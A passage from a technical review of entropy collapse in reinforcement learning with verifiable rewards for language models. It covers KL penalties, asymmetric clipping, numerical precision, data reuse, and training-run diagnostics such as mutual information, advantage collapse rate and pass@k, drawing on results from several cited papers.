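
The paper's alternative, CoKL, keeps only the part that concerns correct answers. At its optimum, the policy is always correct and gives the correct answers the same relative probabilities as the reference did. In continual training on several model sizes, CoKL balanced learning the new task and retaining earlier abilities better than existing penalties did. It requires correct answers from the reference policy and discards problems that have none, so it preserves known solutions but doesn't help the policy find new ones.

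### Conditions that may explain the different results

| Run | Starting model | β | Length | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0001, with resets | About 16,000 GPU hours | Slower fall in entropy |
| *ReToolSQL* | Gemma 4 E4B Instruct | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | More than 100 steps | Slower fall in entropy, accuracy 2.09 points higher |
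| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.001, fixed reference | Second stage of training | Return to the reference, little further gain |
| Shah and colleagues, fresh samples | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 to 1 | 250 steps | Lower accuracy at higher β |
| Shah and colleagues, delayed samples | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.005 | Up to 350 steps | More stable training |

The size of β explains part of the pattern. In the runs where the penalty helped, β was no higher than 0.005, and at 0.05 and above, accuracy fell as β rose. But the helpful and harmful ranges overlap: 0.001 was harmful in the Skywork run and part of a successful schedule in *ReToolSQL*. The runs also differed in estimator and answer length, so the same β may not have constrained the policy equally.

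The starting checkpoint's entropy probably matters more than whether it has been through SFT. A KL penalty can preserve variety only if the reference model has some. The smaller Gemma model started at 0.40 nats, so it had more to preserve than the larger one, which started at 0.17. A penalty also adds little if another part of the recipe already keeps entropy up, as the entropy bonus did in the Skywork runs.

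Timing could account for much of the remaining disagreement. In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the entropy disappeared in the first few hundred steps, so a penalty can preserve the most entropy early on. Later, the policy has moved further from its original reference, and the same penalty holds back more of what it has learned. *ReToolSQL*'s schedule and NVIDIA's resets both reduce the restraint as training proceeds, whereas the Skywork team left it in place. However, *ReToolSQL* compared its schedule only with no penalty. A third run with β fixed at 0.005 would show whether lowering β made the difference.

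## Experiments on clipping, data reuse and numerical precision

Besides the reward and the KL penalty, entropy depends on other training settings, including the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch of answers, and the number format used to store probabilities. Small changes to the clipping limits or the number format have made entropy rise in runs where it would otherwise have collapsed.

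### Why a symmetric limit favours likely tokens

GRPO usually limits the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Within one batch, these limits keep a token with probability 0.01 from rising above 0.012, but they let any token with probability above 0.83 rise to 1.

DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The token at 0.01 can then reach 0.0128. This small difference compounds over batches. If the token rose to its limit in every batch, it would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

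These limits are not strict, because updates to other tokens can still push a token's ratio past them. Petrenko and colleagues prove that clipping keeps the new entropy between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one, but their proof assumes that every token's ratio stays within the limits. Suppose a policy has only two options, and the probability of the likely one rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The other option's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and clipping does not prevent this if the policy never sampled that option. Entropy then drops by 83 per cent.

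### Clipping when there is nothing to learn

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of clipping from the effect of learning. "Clip-high" in the title means clipping at the upper limit, whereas DAPO's Clip-Higher raises that limit and so causes less clipping. Their findings on entropy are therefore consistent. Clipping at the upper limit is called upper clipping below, and clipping at the lower limit is called lower clipping.

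Upper clipping cancels updates that would further raise the probability of a token with positive advantage. Tokens that are already likely can rarely rise by the 20 per cent needed to trigger clipping, so most of the cancelled updates would have made unlikely tokens more likely, and cancelling them lowers entropy. Lower clipping cancels updates that would further lower the probability of a token with negative advantage. Most of these tokens are also unlikely, so cancelling the updates raises entropy.

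To isolate these effects, Park and colleagues gave each answer a random reward of 0 or 1. The covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, which normally drives entropy, then averages out to zero. To a first approximation, the remaining change is

$$
\Delta\mathcal H\approx c\,\big[p_{\text{low}}(\bar Q-\bar Q_{\text{low}})-p_{\text{high}}(\bar Q-\bar Q_{\text{high}})\big],\qquad Q(a)=\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a)+\mathcal H\big).
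$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities of sampling a token whose ratio is beyond the lower or upper limit. $\bar Q$ is the average of Q over all tokens, $\bar Q_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar Q_{\text{high}}$ are its averages over the tokens beyond each limit, and c is a positive constant that includes the learning rate. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, Q is 0.198 and −0.198 respectively, and its average, weighted by probability, is 0.158. The difference in the round brackets is 0.356 if only the unlikely token is beyond a limit, but −0.040 if only the likely token is, which reverses the effect.

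Park and colleagues prove that the differences are positive after one update if a single token has almost all the probability (at least 98.7 per cent for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens). In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had at least 99 per cent of the probability at 63 per cent of positions before training and at 86 per cent of positions after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but not the uncertain ones that contribute most of the entropy.

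Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards and clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Its entropy fell, so upper clipping lowered entropy more than lower clipping raised it. Without upper clipping, entropy rose. Random rewards with symmetric limits also lowered entropy in small Llama and OLMo models. As a control, they trained a network with random weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 nats.

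They also tested clipping with real rewards and AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. After one update to a Qwen2.5-3B model, they made four copies and gave each a second update on the same data, with upper clipping, lower clipping, both or neither. In that second update, upper clipping lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, lower clipping raised it by about 0.0006, and the two together lowered it by about 0.0009.

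With real rewards, entropy fell even without upper clipping, so clipping cannot be the only cause. Removing upper clipping still helped exploration. Over three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5 to 58.5 per cent and left pass@1 at about 38 per cent. Removing lower clipping instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2 per cent, but results varied enough between runs that this drop could be chance. Too much lower clipping made entropy rise sharply. In a separate search on the 3B model, this happened whenever the lower limit was 0.9, but not when it was 0.85.

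### Clipping limits and updates per batch

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, varied the clipping limits and the number of updates per batch. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty, starting from an entropy of 0.366 nats per token. They divided each batch into one, two or four parts and made one update on each, so the later updates used data from a slightly outdated policy. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

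| Updates per batch | Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy (nats per token) | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| 4 | None | None | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

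Entropy fell by 68 per cent with one update per batch, where every probability ratio is 1 and clipping never acts. With four updates per batch, it fell by 82 per cent without clipping and by 95 per cent with the standard symmetric limits. In this model, most of the loss therefore occurred without clipping, and symmetric clipping removed much of the remaining entropy. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 left the policy with 30 times as much entropy.

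Accuracy was much less sensitive. Average pass@1 varied by no more than three percentage points across the table, while pass@64 varied by almost seven. The run with one update per batch had the best pass@64, although its entropy was far lower than the Clip-Higher run's.

With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the standard clipping limits and rose faster under Clip-Higher. Outdated samples may not be the only reason, because four updates per batch also mean four times as many optimiser steps on the same number of answers.

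The harm from extra updates was clearer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Going from one update per batch to four increased the reward on training problems but reduced average pass@1 on the mathematics benchmarks from 26.0 to 21.4 per cent. Pass@64 rose from 53.7 to 57.4 per cent, even though final entropy fell from 0.136 to 0.038 nats.

Jin and colleagues also report that less diverse training data makes entropy fall further. With one update per batch, final entropy was 0.118 nats on the full set of about 17,000 problems and between 0.024 and 0.029 on subsets of 616. To separate diversity from size, they compared random subsets with subsets of the same size drawn from a few clusters of similar problems. The clustered subset gave lower entropy at 2,538 problems (0.087 against 0.104) but higher entropy at 5,031 (0.107 against 0.100). The evidence for an effect of size is therefore much stronger than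 the evidence for an effect of diversity.

Training on the 616 clustered problems gave a pass@1 of 45.1 per cent, slightly better than the 44.1 per cent from training on the full set, but pass@64 was almost five points lower. Clipping did not contribute to this loss of coverage, since these runs made only one update per batch.

### Tokens with positive advantage

Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantage. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the negative-advantage tokens, entropy ended at 0.015 nats, whereas it rose to 0.88 when they left out the positive-advantage tokens instead. They argue that the policy samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding the tokens it samples makes likely tokens even more likely.

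This explanation is incomplete, because unlikely tokens receive larger updates when the policy samples them. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and every sample has an advantage of 1. With a step size of 1, the likely token's logit rises by 0.1 when the policy samples that token and falls by 0.9 when it samples the other. The policy samples the likely token nine times as often, so the changes cancel on average.

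Something else must upset this balance. Correct answers may contain more of the likely tokens, which the covariance law requires for entropy to fall. Park and colleagues' results suggest that clipping at the upper bound could also upset it, by cancelling some of the rare, large updates that raise the probability of unlikely tokens. In training on negative advantages, clipping at the lower bound cancels some of the large updates that lower their probability, which would help explain why entropy rose.

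In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens by both their probability and the sign of their advantage. They adjusted clipping for one group at a time, counting tokens with a probability above 0.7 as likely and those below 0.3 as unlikely.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
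| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A positive advantage therefore does not always lower entropy. Chen and colleagues used this pattern to make each clipping limit depend on the token's current probability, looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones. The rule steadily raised entropy when applied to the upper limit and steadily reduced it when applied to the lower limit.

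Jin and colleagues propose Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies the loss of every positive-advantage token by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the version that responds to entropy, λ starts at 0, then after each step falls by 0.05 if entropy is below 0.2 nats and rises by 0.05 otherwise. Two simpler versions raise λ on a fixed schedule. The method uses only the sign of the advantage, so lowering λ also weakens the updates that make unlikely tokens more probable. This makes it less selective than Chen and colleagues' rule.

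The responsive version kept entropy near its target. With four updates per batch, it raised average pass@1 from 45.0 to 45.7 per cent and pass@64 from 71.3 to 73.2 per cent. But dropping the gradients of a small random share of positive-advantage tokens gave 44.9 per cent for pass@1 and 73.1 per cent for pass@64, so most of the gain in pass@64 did not require the adaptive weight. On Llama, reweighting raised pass@1 only from 21.4 to 21.6 per cent, well below the 26.0 per cent that ordinary GRPO reached with one update per batch.

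### Rounding errors in the probability ratio

Most language-model training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range of values but keeps only two or three significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to this format before calculating the probability ratio used for clipping, even if earlier calculations used 32 bits. For a token with probability 0.01, whose log-probability is about −4.6, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/32 apart, so the calculated ratio changes in steps of about 3 per cent. For a token with probability 0.9, the steps are only about 0.05 per cent.

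Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding raises the ratio on average. For example, if the log-ratio is equally likely to be 0.03 too high or 0.03 too low, a true ratio of 1 comes out as 1.0305 or 0.9704, which average 1.0005. This upward bias makes the upper limit take effect too early and the lower limit too late, which works against Clip-Higher. In their DAPO runs, rounding caused more tokens to hit the upper limit and fewer to hit the lower one.

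However, the average bias is too small to explain much. Their formula gives a bias of 0.008 per cent for a token with probability 0.01, which is equivalent to lowering a limit of 1.28 by 0.0001. The coarse rounding steps probably matter more. Near the upper limit, the calculated ratio jumps from 1.245 to 1.284, so a true ratio of 1.27 is usually calculated as 1.284 and the token loses its gradient too early. Near the lower limit, it jumps from 0.804 to 0.779, so a true ratio of 0.795 is usually calculated as 0.804 and the token keeps a gradient that clipping should have removed. Both errors fit the pattern in the DAPO runs.

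Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1 per cent of tokens. If it still changes the course of training, a very small fraction of tokens must strongly affect entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the log-probabilities in full precision. They also switched training from bfloat16 to float16, which has a narrower range but three more bits of precision. The switch greatly reduces a different error, which arises because the program that generates the answers and the one that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

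They tested both fixes on the DAPO recipe with Qwen3-8B and AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes code to operate simulated apps. Entropy collapsed with the original software settings, despite Clip-Higher, but rose rapidly with both fixes. Each result averages three runs, and the model, tasks and algorithm were the same, so this is strong evidence that numerical errors can determine whether entropy falls or rises.

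Rising entropy does not always improve accuracy. In the repaired DAPO runs with Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics, entropy had risen by 519 per cent at the best checkpoint. The model solved 43 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51 per cent under ordinary GRPO.

### Training only on fresh samples

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. It doesn't use the ratio, so rounding the ratio doesn't affect it. Petrenko and colleagues made one RLOO update on each complete batch, so every update used fresh samples. In their GRPO runs, they went through each batch twice in smaller portions. Entropy fell by nearly 90 per cent over training with GRPO and by considerably less with RLOO.

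The losses were smaller at the best checkpoints, which often came before the end of training. The table gives results for the standard AppWorld test and AIME 2024.

| Model and task | Entropy change, GRPO | Entropy change, RLOO | Score, GRPO | Score, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | −64% | +4% | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | −57% | −36% | 67% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | −47% | −29% | 45% | 47% |
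| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | +40% | +28% | 51% | 53% |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not explain why it lost more entropy than RLOO on AppWorld. LOOP, a variant without this division, lost 53 and 60 per cent of its entropy, about as much as GRPO. RLOO reuses no data, does not clip and makes fewer updates than LOOP, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these three differences.

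The result also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld, RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly, whereas GRPO's and LOOP's did not. This model initially solved close to 40 per cent of the standard test tasks, compared with under 10 per cent for the Qwen3 models. Under the covariance law, its higher initial success rate could explain RLOO's collapse, but not why GRPO and LOOP avoided it with the same model.

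Training can also be unstable when every update uses fresh samples. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Training was stable with two updates per batch, but with only one update per batch, the reward rose and then collapsed, and the policy moved far from its starting point. A small KL penalty did not prevent this.

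Zhang and colleagues blame the collapse on the lack of any limit on the size of the policy's changes while clipping was inactive. Training with one update per batch became stable when they excluded answers to which the current policy already gave a very high average probability per token. This collapse is a fall in reward, which is different from entropy collapse. It took more than 300 steps to appear, so a short trial with fresh samples could miss it.

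### How many collapses were numerical artefacts?

Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some previously reported entropy collapses may have been artefacts of numerical precision. In their DAPO runs, rounding worked against Clip-Higher, the mechanism meant to preserve entropy. This makes their suggestion plausible for recipes that rely on Clip-Higher, make several updates per batch and use the same software defaults.

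Even so, numerical errors do not explain most of the evidence. Entropy fell by 68 per cent in Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch, where rounding could not have affected clipping because the two log-probabilities in each ratio were the same. Cui and colleagues also saw entropy fall without reusing samples. A mismatch between the generation and training programs could have contributed in both cases, but neither team tested this.

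Later runs by Petrenko and colleagues also suggest that numerical precision does not fully explain entropy collapse. Those runs apparently included the precision fixes, judging by the rise in DAPO's entropy in the same set of experiments, yet GRPO still lost more than half its entropy on AppWorld. Rounding of the ratio also cannot explain RLOO's collapse on Qwen2.5-32B. Conversely, Clip-Higher kept entropy high in Jin and colleagues' runs without any reported change to numerical precision, so the default precision settings do not always stop it from working.

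A direct test would repeat several published runs that collapsed, using full-precision log-probabilities alone, float16 alone, both, or neither. If entropy still fell with both fixes, the collapse would need another explanation. Petrenko and colleagues' reversal shows what the two fixes can do together in one recipe, but not how many earlier results they would change.

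## What monitoring of training runs can detect

Most of the experiments on KL penalties and clipping used entropy as their main warning sign. A training log can also record the size of the gradient and of the weight updates, the divergence from the reference policy, and the share of zero-variance groups. Separate tests can measure pass@k. Each of these measurements can change for several reasons, so a single reading rarely identifies the fault.

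### Mean token entropy

Training logs usually report entropy averaged over the tokens of the sampled answers. Within one training recipe, this average can be used early in a run to predict later accuracy, as Cui and colleagues did.

Entropy is less useful for comparing training recipes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compares six methods of training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same problems and sampling settings for each method. The table shows the 3B results on MATH500. Its last column compares the number of distinct solution strategies among correct answers with the starting model's. The count gives more weight to common strategies, so two equally common ones count as 2, while a 90:10 split counts as 1.38.

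| Method | Accuracy | pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its final accuracy was within three percentage points of GRPO's. Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy. KL-Cov, which preserved more entropy late in training, did slightly worse than GRPO.

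However, GTPO also had by far the lowest pass@64 and retained the fewest strategies at both model sizes. Near-zero entropy was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, but it did coincide with lost coverage. Even that relationship was inconsistent, because Clip-Cov had low entropy and good coverage. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

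A fall in mean entropy is ambiguous partly because wrong answers usually have higher token entropy than correct ones. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same questions and found this pattern in all 12 trained models, though for the two GTPO models the difference was within the margin of error. If correct answers average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.4, a rise in the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent lowers mean entropy from 0.34 to 0.24 nats, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied.

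Yu and colleagues also tested the covariance law on pairs of successive checkpoints. It gave the right direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7 per cent in the size of the change. The calculation requires the logit changes that training has already produced, so it can explain a fall in entropy only after it has happened.

Simpler measures, such as answer length and format, can help detect failures that entropy might not explain. Late in training, the accuracy of the 7B Clip-Cov run fell to almost zero within 400 steps. Its answers ran up to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent.

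### Reasoning that ignores the problem

Entropy can also look normal when a model has stopped responding to its input, which Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call template collapse. For example, a model might write many differently worded plans for each puzzle but draw them from the same set regardless of the puzzle. In *RAGEN-2*, they found template collapse in language models trained on puzzles and other tasks, many of which take several turns.

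If X is the input and Z the model's reasoning, the total variety of reasoning splits into two parts:

$$
H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).
$$

Ordinary entropy measures track H(Z | X), the variety of reasoning Z for a given input X. Mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. In template collapse, mutual information falls while H(Z | X) stays high.

Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information by calculating how probable each reasoning text in a training batch is under every prompt in that batch. One version counts how often a text is most probable under its own prompt, which would happen by chance 1.56 per cent of the time with 64 prompts. Another version takes the text's log-probability under its own prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability across all prompts. For a whole text, this difference can't exceed the logarithm of the number of prompts,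 which is 2.08 nats for a batch of eight, so an estimate from a small batch can't separate strong dependence on the prompt from very strong dependence.

In one study's training runs, mutual information fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and data filters, the best version of the mutual information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The correlations for entropy were between −0.14 and −0.11.

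In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues ranked prompts from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by how much the reward varied between attempts. They then trained four models, each on one quarter of the ranking.

| Prompts used for training | Task success | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
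| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The model trained on the lowest quarter had higher entropy than the one trained on the second quarter, but its success rate was only slightly more than half as high. Mutual information tracked success better than entropy did in this comparison.

In a different Sokoban experiment, however, keeping only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle raised success from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent while the mutual-information score dropped from 0.83 to 0.20. Given this result and the modest correlation of 0.39, a fall in mutual information is a reason to read some of the model's reasoning, but not enough to stop a run.

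### Entropy of correct answers only

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a measure that ignores variety among wrong answers. They define effective entropy as

$$
\mathcal H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_o r(o)\,\pi(o)\log\pi(o),
$$

where r(o) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Spreading probability over more kinds of mistake leaves it unchanged.

Effective entropy still depends on accuracy as well as diversity, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. If m correct answers share a total probability of p equally, the effective entropy is p log(m/p). Ten correct answers with a combined probability of 0.2 give 0.78 nats, while three with a combined probability of 0.9 give 1.08. A policy can therefore lose most of its correct answers and still gain effective entropy by becoming more accurate. Longer answers also tend to raise the measure, because a text's log-probability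 is a sum over its tokens.

Fu and colleagues therefore tested diversity separately. They compared two 7B models, one trained with GRPO and the other to increase effective entropy, on 441 MATH500 problems that each model had solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. They took eight correct answers per problem from each model, so higher accuracy could not inflate the number of strategies found, and grouped the answers by mathematical strategy. The GRPO model used an average of 2.31 strategies per problem, and the other model used 2.68.

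This tests for lost alternatives more directly than any of the entropy measures, but it leaves out problems that either model rarely solves.

### Gradient norm and the size of weight updates

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient across all the network's weights. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the part of the gradient from the reward separately from the part from the KL penalty and entropy bonus. The reward part grew with reward variance, while the other part stayed about the same. The total norm can therefore look normal even when the reward contributes little to it.

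A large reward gradient can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues made the results of moves in a navigation game more random, selecting prompts with high reward variance helped less. At 80 per cent randomness or more, it no longer helped, presumably because most of the variation in reward came from chance.

In GRPO, the norm partly reflects the share of zero-variance groups. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the squared advantages in a group add up to

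$$
\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i^2=\frac{G\,\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\epsilon)^2},
$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, σ is either zero or at least 0.33. The sum is therefore almost exactly 8 whether one answer is right or four are, and zero if all eight agree. If the norm falls, the log should show whether zero-variance groups have become more common. Even then, the norm can't distinguish a trapped policy from a finished one.

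The size of a weight update is the length of the change in the weights from one step to the next. It depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one, because the optimiser keeps running averages of them. If every gradient suddenly became ten times smaller, Adam's updates would also shrink about tenfold at first. With the decay rate of its longer average set to the common value of 0.999, they would take several thousand steps to grow back, which is longer than many RLVR runs. If the gradients became exactly zero, momentum would keep the weights moving, and after 20 steps the updates would still be about 12 per cent of their former size.

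A normal update size shows that the weights are changing but not that the changes are useful. A small update may mean that rewards no longer differ, that past gradients were unusually large, or that the policy has finished learning. Update size also can't reveal dormant neurons or other damage within the network. The comparisons of monitoring measures by Wang and colleagues and by He, Sun and colleagues do not include update size, so they don't show whether it predicts final performance.

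### Divergence from the reference policy

Training software usually uses the policy's own answers to estimate the KL divergence, for example by averaging the K1 estimate over the sampled tokens. A rapid fall in the KL estimate toward zero can indicate that a penalty has become too strong, as in the Skywork run.

The divergence is much less sensitive to lost alternatives. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that once a correct method has become extremely unlikely, the policy's samples may no longer contain it. Dropping a method that the reference policy uses in a tenth of its answers, as in the earlier 9:1 example, adds only 0.105 nats to the divergence over the whole answer. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages about 0.0001 nats per token, which a slight change in wording could easily outweigh.

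One way to detect that a policy has lost a solution method is to store correct answers from the reference policy and track their probability under the current one. If the policy stops using a method, the stored answers that use it become less probable. Changes in wording also lower the probability of stored answers, so someone still has to check whether the policy has lost the method or only a way of phrasing it.

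### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He, Sun and colleagues define the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold τ, typically one millionth:

$$
\mathrm{ACR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\sigma_j<\tau],
$$

where N is the number of groups and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of rewards in group j. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is simply the share of zero-variance groups. It requires no extra samples.

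In the paper's GRPO runs on six Qwen2.5 models, the average ACR was between 28 and 45 per cent. The paper describes this as the share of batches affected, but it defines ACR as a share of groups. If a batch had eight independent groups, each with a 40 per cent chance of zero reward variance, all eight would have zero variance in fewer than one batch in a thousand.

He, Sun and colleagues then tested whether the rate gives early warning. They trained models in 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. The average ACR over the first 100 steps explained about 62 per cent of the variance in final accuracy on MATH-500. The best-fitting line was

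$$
\text{final accuracy}=51.4-29.6\times\mathrm{ACR}_{100},
$$

with accuracy in per cent. It predicts 45.5 per cent for an early rate of 0.2 and 33.6 per cent for a rate of 0.6.

This does not establish that the rate affects accuracy, because the configurations differed in ways that could affect both. Larger models generally had lower rates, but they would probably also have been more accurate at equal rates. Larger groups lower the rate even when the policy is no better at the problems. The virtual-sample method AVSPO reduced the rate and raised accuracy, but it also changes the updates, so the accuracy gain cannot be attributed to the lower rate alone.

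The formula also fails on some of the paper's other runs. It can predict at most 51.4 per cent, but Qwen2.5-14B reached 72.5 per cent with GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version had similar average rates over training (37 and 35 per cent), but their final accuracies were 36.8 and 68.9 per cent. A high early rate is a reason to inspect a run, but it does not determine its final accuracy.

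Groups with zero variance are either all correct, which is usually a sign of success, or all wrong, which is not. A log should therefore record the two separately. In the GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 24.8 per cent of groups were all wrong and 15.2 per cent were all correct.

Agreement within groups can also increase because training is succeeding. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. The share of problems with at least seven of eight answers correct rose from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent, but accuracy on the test problems stayed at around 72 per cent.

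Exact ties are less common when rewards can take many values. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps and instead measured the share of advantages smaller than 0.01 in size, which rose from 14 to 48 per cent. This measure is less specific than the ACR because it also includes answers whose reward happens to be close to the average of a group with varied rewards.

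### pass@k and the problems behind the average

pass@k measures coverage more directly than any of these signals, but it is expensive. Sampling 256 answers to each of 500 problems takes 128,000 answers per checkpoint. The cost can be worthwhile. On two hard benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues found that average pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

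Zhou argues that such losses concentrate on problems the starting model rarely solves. These "boundary" problems have success rates between about 0.2 and 10 per cent, where the lower limit gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. A problem with a success rate of 1 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of a correct answer in 256 attempts, but only an 8 per cent chance in a group of eight. It therefore counts almost fully toward pass@256, yet training seldom reinforces its solution. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO training led to losses on problems of this kind.

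*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses the term "polarisation" for the same pattern, in which success rates rise toward 100% on some problems and fall on others.

An overall fall in pass@k can also hide new abilities. Yuan and colleagues tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the policy stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these changes may be luck, since a policy with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

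pass@k also says nothing about how many ways a policy can solve a problem. Once the success rate is one in eight, pass@256 is practically 100 per cent, and it stays there if the policy abandons all but one of its methods.

### Solutions lost at the first step

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured this kind of loss on Countdown, a task in which the policy must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution to a problem, so they could calculate the share that a policy found in 320 attempts. They studied a PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B and a GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of that model.

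| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The policies also found fewer of the solutions to problems they could still solve. On 58 problems solved at both PPO checkpoints, the share of solutions found fell from 56.4 to 28.6 per cent.

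Zhou and Li scored known solutions under early and late checkpoints to locate the loss within an answer. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens up to the first operation fell by an average of 4.50 nats, which makes a token about 90 times less likely. The log-probability of later tokens fell by only 0.28 nats. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

The policy was then given the first number and operation of a solution, in text such as "Let me try: 4 *", and wrote the rest. At the end of the PPO run, it completed a solution with that first step 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent after a neutral opening. In the GRPO run, the corresponding rates were 18.8 and 10.4 per cent.

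The PPO comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the neutral opening made the policy worse. After that opening, the policy found any valid solution only 6.0 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent in ordinary sampling. A correct first step also makes the remaining problem easier, but the policy still did three times better than choosing the rest at random, which would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

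The strongest evidence comes from 28 first steps that had led to solutions at training step 50 but not in any of 320 attempts at training step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these first steps, the later policy completed a solution 52.9 per cent of the time and the earlier one 47.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The later policy could still complete these solutions but no longer began them on its own.

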